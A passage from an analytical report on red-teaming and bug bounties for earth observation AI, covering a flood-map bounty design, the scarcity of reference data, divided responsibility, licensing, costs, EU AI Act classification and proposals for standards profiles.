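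A total of 3 or 4 points earns $250, 5 or 6 earns $1,000, and 7 or more earns $4,000. The third row gives more points to confident errors because a planner has no reason to check them. Suppose the map missed 12 of the 20 test points, or 60 per cent. If 340 people lived near the reported water and the map's stated uncertainty there was 8 per cent, the report would score 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 and earn $4,000. With only 60 people nearby, it would score 6 and earn $1,000. This would encourage testers to concentrate on populated areas, which suits emergency planners but not ecologists.

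The rule for duplicates adapts one from Planet's 2022 terms, under which the company paid only for the first reproducible report and gave one reward for several vulnerabilities with the same cause. Under the adapted rule, two reports are duplicates if they describe the same condition, even in different countries. The first complete report gets the full reward. A later one from another region gets a quarter of that amount if it arrives before the fix, because its photographs help show how far the flaw extends.

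Organisations also often reject reports of problems they already knew about. ESA marks these as duplicates, and Google (2023) excluded them from rewards for its AI products. Outsiders usually can't check what an organisation knew. The flood map's operator therefore has to publish a dated list of known flaws, and can reject a report as already known only if the flaw was on the list when the report arrived.

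Within 90 days of confirming a flaw, the operator must publish a description of it and say what it has done in response. It can release a corrected version, extend the mask to willow plantations, or add a warning while it works on a correction. If it releases a corrected version, it must publish new results for the 20 plantations and for a sample of ordinary farmland, in case the correction has made the map worse elsewhere. Extending the mask is quicker, but it leaves planners without information about the plantations.

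The design's weakest point is its need for reference data. Sentinel-1 passes over at around 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. local time. Both times are dark in northern Europe in December, so a drone pilot photographing a flood may have less than an hour of daylight before the three-hour limit runs out. A longer limit would allow more photographs but make it harder to know whether the water had moved.

Reviewers need reference data too, and may not find photographs of 20 other flooded plantations. They could check five instead and confirm the flaw if the map missed at least three. A map that found 85 per cent of the water would fail this test only about 3 times in 100, but a map that found only 40 per cent would pass it about one time in three.

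People with drones, river gauges and archives of aerial photographs are mostly in richer countries, so the bounty would probably attract few reports from the places where the map had been checked least. The operator could use part of the prize money to commission photographs there, but it would then have to decide where to look, which a bounty is supposed to leave to outsiders.

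## What keeps earth observation organisations from adopting these practices?

Earth observation organisations rarely red-team their models or reward people who find wrong outputs. There are seven plausible reasons for this, including the shortage of reference data, which would hamper a bounty for the flood map. Nobody appears to have surveyed these organisations about their reasons, so most of the evidence is indirect.

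Three recent documents come closest to answering this question. UNOOSA's *Ensuring Responsible AI in Space and Earth Observation* (2025) is a policy brief from the United Nations' office for space affairs. Space4Climate's *The Vital Next Step for Decision-Grade Geo-AI* (2026) is a short briefing on trust from a British network for climate data from space. Innovate UK's *The GeoAI UK Outlook* (2026) summarises three private dinners in London, to which the UK's innovation agency invited 24 leaders from government, business, defence and research. Two geospatial consultancies helped write the report. The guests mostly discussed why organisations hesitate to use geospatial AI, rather than why they don't test it.

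### Failures are hard to prove

Someone who reports a software vulnerability can reproduce it for the company, but a missed flood usually can't be reproduced because the water drains away. Proving the error takes evidence from the day of the flood, which optical satellites may not supply. Geoawesome's *Rethinking Benchmarks in GeoAI* points out that clouds often hide floodwater during the storms when people most need a map.

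The scarcity of reference data is well documented. The team that mapped Europe's forest biomass had field data on timber volume from only four sites, and UNOOSA describes the evidence on how geospatial foundation models perform in real use as limited. It is reasonable to infer that this scarcity discourages testers, since a tester who can't prove a failure can't expect a reward for it.

Earth observation organisations lack good test data, as other fields do, and the evidence of an error can also be lost before it reaches the ground. Some satellites now carry small computers that discard unusable images to save transmission time. If the software mistakes a flood for cloud and deletes the image, nobody can check the decision afterwards, whereas a hospital can usually go back to the patient's records. The operator could estimate how often useful images are lost by transmitting a random sample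 of those marked for deletion. If none of 300 sampled images were worth keeping, that would suggest that fewer than about 1 per cent of the discarded images were useful.

Researchers have nevertheless found many failures without new fieldwork. REOBench damaged existing images and measured how much models' scores fell. Researchers could also tell without a site visit that a classifier was wrong to label open water in the Netherlands as crops.

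The cheapest way to find errors without reference data is to look for contradictions between a model's outputs. Suppose a model maps crops from an image taken on 3 June and again from one taken on 8 June. Farmers rarely replace a crop in five days, so wherever the two maps disagree, at least one of them is almost certainly wrong. If they disagree on 12 per cent of pixels, their average error rate must be at least 6 per cent. The true rate could be much higher, because both maps can make the same mistake. A bug bounty that accepted contradictions as evidence would be open to people who can't collect reference data themselves.

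### Responsibility is divided

The flood map depends on a satellite operator, a data centre that processes the signal, three research institutes that supply the algorithms, and the EU emergency service that provides the map. A planner who notices a missed flood can't tell which organisation caused the error, and each can reasonably suspect another. A red team might need permission from all of them.

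The guests at Innovate UK's dinners named fragmented ownership and unclear accountability among the main barriers to wider use of geospatial AI. They were talking largely about single organisations, where one department sets the strategy and another runs the system. The problem is likely to be worse in a chain of separate organisations because no single manager can settle a dispute, though this is an inference from what the guests said.

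EU law places little responsibility on satellite operators. The AI Act gives the main duties to the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system and puts it on the market. Via Satellite (2024) observed that none of the Act's prohibitions seemed to cover merely supplying data to an AI system. An operator can therefore sell images and leave the testing to its customers.

Software products also combine work from many suppliers, but the software industry still set up disclosure programmes. The US Defense Department runs a separate programme for its contractors. *The EU Space Act*, a commentary on a proposed law, says that European space operators would have to pass on their security obligations in contracts with suppliers. The law would not make suppliers responsible for inaccurate maps, but a customer could do so with a similar contract clause.

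Divided responsibility is therefore manageable, and it also occurs outside earth observation. The cheapest measure is to name one contact for the whole product and keep the intermediate files for, say, 90 days. When someone reports a missed flood, staff can check the calibrated image. If the flood is visible there but two of the three algorithms missed it, the report goes to the teams behind those two algorithms. If the flood is visible only in the raw image, the data centre should investigate. If it isn't visible in either image, the radar probably couldn't detect it, and the service should consider extending the exclusion mask.

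### Licences, secrecy and blind spots

A tester who finds an error may be unable to share the proof, because it is usually an image and a commercial licence may forbid republishing it. UNOOSA notes that some organisations restrict access to satellite data for commercial or national advantage. *OGC Innovation iDays 2025 Frankfurt* (Jørgensen, 2026) describes control over one's own data as a central theme of a conference on geospatial AI. Jørgensen reports that technology companies, governments and armed forces all insist on this control, and finds their insistence ironic because their separate systems can exchange data only through open standards.

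Publishing a flaw can also help people evade detection. If a deforestation alert misses clearings smaller than half a hectare, an illegal logger who learned this could clear 0.4 hectares at a time. Software companies face a similar danger until they release a patch, but a satellite's blind spot may result from its pixel size or the timing of its orbit, which no software update can change. In that case, delaying publication by 90 days would only postpone the harm.

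There is no direct evidence that fear of revealing a blind spot has prevented a test, although an organisation with that fear would be unlikely to say so. Secrecy about results is better documented. For example, the US geospatial intelligence agency hasn't named the models it has accredited.

Secrecy can't explain the lack of adoption where data are open. Anyone can download and republish images from the Sentinel satellites, yet the public services built on them don't appear to reward reports of wrong outputs either. The flood map's published exclusion mask even shows where the map can't reliably detect flooding. Publishing this information does no harm, because there is no adversary who could use it to hide a flood.

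Operators could therefore ask whether anyone under observation could exploit each flaw. If not, they can publish the flaw in full. If so, they can publish how often the product fails in each region and give the exact conditions that cause failures only to vetted users. For the licensing problem, the cheapest measure is a clause that lets customers publish a small extract, perhaps one square kilometre, as evidence of an error. This would cost the image supplier almost nothing, since such an extract would rarely replace a purchase.

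### Small firms and finished projects

According to Innovate UK, small and medium-sized firms face procurement rules that favour established suppliers, and many lack the staff to put geospatial AI into operation. They also struggle to show a return on investment within a short budget cycle. These firms will probably pay for features that customers can see before they pay for tests that might expose embarrassing flaws.

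When the grant that funds a model ends, the researchers move to other projects, and there may be nobody left to read a report of a flaw. Research software of every kind has this problem, not just models for satellite images. Bug bounties worked for software because someone could fix what testers found.

Lack of money doesn't explain the behaviour of the largest organisations. NASA, the European Space Agency and Google have specialists and large budgets, and they don't pay for reports of wrong maps either. Testing also doesn't have to be expensive. The outside test at Changi General Hospital in Singapore took the hospital and the tester about 30 hours in total, and the team that attacked SkyWatch's satellite-search agent used a free Microsoft program.

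Funders could solve much of the problem by reserving part of each grant. At an illustrative rate of $100 an hour, 2 per cent of a $200,000 grant would buy 40 hours of an outsider's time. Another 2 per cent would pay someone to handle reports for 20 hours a year for two years after the project ends. After that, the team could label the model as unmaintained.

Finding an outside tester may be harder than paying for one. A good tester of a radar model has to understand both radar and how people attack AI. Guests at Innovate UK's dinners said that many organisations lack the expertise even to commission geospatial AI or interpret its results. Several small firms could share one specialist, who could not make a living from a single 40-hour contract.

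### Law and buyers rarely demand it

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act imposes a direct duty of accuracy only on high-risk systems. The Act encourages providers of other systems to adopt voluntary codes of conduct, according to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026). An earth observation company therefore has to know which of its products count as high-risk.

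The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) include several examples involving satellite images or natural disasters. The guidelines are not binding, but Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) describes them as the reference text for classification decisions made before the high-risk duties apply in December 2027. In general, a system's class depends on the purpose its provider intends rather than the sensor. The first seven rows of this table follow the Commission's examples, and the last two come from the Act's list of exclusions.

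| Use | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying flood-prone regions or modelling how a wildfire might spread | Not high-risk | It is general forecasting with no link to dispatch |
| Predicting a wildfire and recommending where to send crews | High-risk | It guides the dispatch of emergency services |
| Using weather data to suggest where to place flood barriers in advance, for a commander to confirm | Listed, but exempt | It only prepares a decision that people make |
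| Flagging people in satellite images so that border guards can respond | High-risk | It detects people for border control |
| Finding people in distress at sea, only in order to rescue them | Not high-risk | Its purpose is to save lives |
| Linking water levels to the control of locks, to protect road traffic | High-risk if the user is officially a critical entity | It is a safety component |
| Mapping crime by neighbourhood without profiling individuals | Not high-risk | It assesses places, not people |
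| Any use solely for military, defence or national security purposes | Outside the Act | Article 2 excludes it, whoever the supplier is |
| A model developed and used only for scientific research | Outside the Act | Article 2 excludes it |

By this reasoning, the Copernicus flood map is probably not high-risk, because it shows where the water is but doesn't decide where to send help. If a company built the map into a tool that recommended where to send rescue boats, the tool would be high-risk. The European Commission would treat AI components that jointly influence a decision as a single system, so the company would need evidence of the map's accuracy. Fieldfisher's *EU adopts new AI Act* notes that the Act also affects businesses that supply components for high-risk systems.

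Farm subsidies are harder to classify. EU countries already use satellite images to check whether farmers qualify, and an AI system is high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who receives an "essential" public benefit. The Commission's examples of such benefits include sickness pay and social housing, which suggests that farm payments don't count. But its list isn't complete, and the Commission treats a self-employed person as an individual rather than a company, so a farmer who lives on the subsidy might be able to argue that it is essential.

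Gevaert, Šćepanović and Bernaz (2026) conclude in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Earth observation* that many current earth observation systems aren't autonomous enough to be high-risk, though they expect more to qualify in future. The Commission's draft gives autonomy less weight. The system in its wildfire example is high-risk even though it supports staff and doesn't replace their decisions. Human control matters mainly when a provider claims an exemption, for instance because the system only prepares a decision.

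GeoAI and the Law's *When is Your GeoAI System “High-Risk”?*, a newsletter edited by the lawyer Kevin Pomfret, points out that that exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and that profiling includes evaluating someone's location or movements. The newsletter also warns that if a company markets a tool for almost any purpose, the draft counts high-risk uses as part of the tool's intended purpose unless the company excludes them consistently in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough. This could affect companies that sell general object-detection software for satellite images.

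The exclusions also have limits. A product sold to both an army and a civilian border agency is still subject to the Act for its civilian use. Article 2 doesn't exempt open-source systems that someone puts on the market or into service as high-risk systems, although Gevaert and colleagues describe open-source systems as excluded.

Even high-risk status wouldn't necessarily lead to outside testing, because for most of the listed uses the provider checks its own compliance. Article 15 of the Act requires measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and inputs designed to fool a model. A sensible provider would test those measures by attacking them, but it could do so in private, and the Act doesn't require anyone to offer a bug bounty.

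The clearest call for red-teaming in this field is in a brief from UNOOSA, the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs. UNOOSA asks companies to red-team on-board autonomy (software that makes decisions on the spacecraft) as part of their internal safety reviews. It also asks governments for guidance that sets minimum standards for documenting and evaluating geospatial foundation models, with measures of robustness, energy use and social impact. These are only recommendations, and they apply to civilian uses. UNOOSA doesn't propose bug bounties, and the red-teaming it recommends doesn't cover maps made on the ground.

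Buyers could demand more than the law does. The US geospatial intelligence agency already does, in that accreditation may help a company win its contracts. Nobody seems to have counted how many other tenders for satellite products require adversarial testing, so the claim that buyers seldom require it rests on the lack of known examples. European law may eventually increase the pressure. E+H's *From Satellites to Data* reports that a compromise text of the proposed EU Space Act focuses much more on the data that satellites produce, although the passages it describes are meant mainly to stop operators from moving abroad to avoid the rules.

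Singapore's pilot went ahead without legal pressure, but Changi General Hospital and Standard Chartered could use existing rules to decide what counted as a failure. A company that sells crop maps usually has no sector regulator to set such rules, so weak demand is a somewhat bigger obstacle in earth observation than in medicine or finance.

The cheapest measure is to add a paragraph to the tender. It could require the supplier to report accuracy in the region where the buyer will use the product, name a contact for reports of wrong outputs, and give a tester chosen by the buyer two weeks of access. Bidders would add the cost to their prices, but the buyer wouldn't need to wait for a new law. Innovate UK's guests said that geospatial AI is concentrated in areas such as defence, disaster response and environmental monitoring, where governments are major customers, so public buyers are well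 placed to start.

### Accuracy scores and peer review seem sufficient

Earth observation researchers were comparing maps with reference data long before AI developers began red-teaming chatbots. A team with a good accuracy score and a published paper may see no reason to invite attacks as well. The evidence for this attitude comes from researchers' practices rather than their statements. The two contradictory maps of central African forest carbon both had good accuracy scores, and Geoawesome still sees a need to warn against relying on random test splits.

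Space4Climate says that technical capability is "no longer in question" and that the main task is building trust in the results. It wants suppliers to document where their data came from, explain each processing step and provide ways to detect interference. These requests are sensible, but its confidence about capability is premature while published research can't show which geospatial foundation model is best. Buyers also need to know how often maps are wrong in the places they care about, because even a well-documented map can be wrong.

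Many people in the field already doubt that accuracy scores are sufficient. Researchers in the field wrote the harshest criticism of its tests, and UNOOSA recommends that evaluators look beyond accuracy, for instance at how models cope with noise, outages and adversarial inputs. Accuracy scores are sometimes sufficient, though. Nobody has much reason to attack most maps of crops or forests, and a random sample of the whole map measures how often it is wrong, which a red team can't do. Accuracy scores are a poor guide when conditions have changed since the test or someone has a motive to make the model err.

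The easiest improvement is to publish results for each region and season alongside the average, since the data already exist. Readers would have to allow for chance, however. Suppose a map detects 85 per cent of flooded points in every region, and a team tests it on 400 flooded points, 50 in each of eight regions. The margin of error, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 3.5 percentage points for the whole sample but about 10 for each region. By chance alone, the lowest of the eight scores will typically be around 78 per cent. A score of 78 would therefore justify only collecting new points in that region and testing again, whereas a score of 60 would be a clear warning. Journals could ask for this breakdown without changing how they review papers.

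### General AI standards have other systems in mind

A thousand pixels from one satellite image may amount to only a few independent tests, whereas a tester can write a thousand unrelated questions for a chatbot. An organisation following a general AI standard that calls for adequate test data has to work this out for itself. ISO's planned standard on testing text-generating AI is even less relevant to earth observation.

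Innovate UK's guests, by contrast, criticised the methods that geospatial organisations already use. They said that metadata standards and audit trails suit analyses that follow fixed steps, but work poorly for models that combine many kinds of data or change over time. A mapmaker that uses AI may therefore find that neither geospatial standards nor AI standards fit its work.

The mismatch is real, but there is little sign that it has stopped earth observation organisations from adopting general AI standards, and none appears to have reported trying to apply one and failing. ISO's other red-teaming project is meant to cover any type of AI, and ETSI's security baseline already does. The guests recommended building on existing regulation rather than creating separate rules for AI. Other specialised fields also have to adapt general standards, though the details are different for maps.

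The cheapest solution is a profile, a short document that explains how to apply an existing standard in one field. The Open Geospatial Consortium or CEOS, the space agencies' committee, could write one. It would partly provide the shared definitions and validation methods that Space4Climate wants and the minimum standards that UNOOSA has asked governments to develop. A few of its entries might look like this.

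| General requirement | What it could mean for a map |
|---|---|
| Keep test data separate from training data | Report how far each test point is from the nearest training point, in distance and in time |
| Use enough test cases | Count floods, fields or forests, not pixels |
| Test under foreseeable conditions | Include at least one region, season and sensor that is absent from the training data |
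| State known limitations | Mark unreliable areas on the map itself |
| Make failures reproducible | Record the place, date, image identifier and map version |
| Test against an adversary | State who might gain from a wrong map and whether they could alter the image, the training data or the ground |

A producer could fill in most of these entries from existing records. The last one requires new thinking but could also save money. For example, a producer of forest maps might conclude that only illegal loggers would gain from a wrong map, and that they can choose when and where to cut but can't alter the images. Its red team could then skip tests with altered pixels and look for clearings that the map misses.
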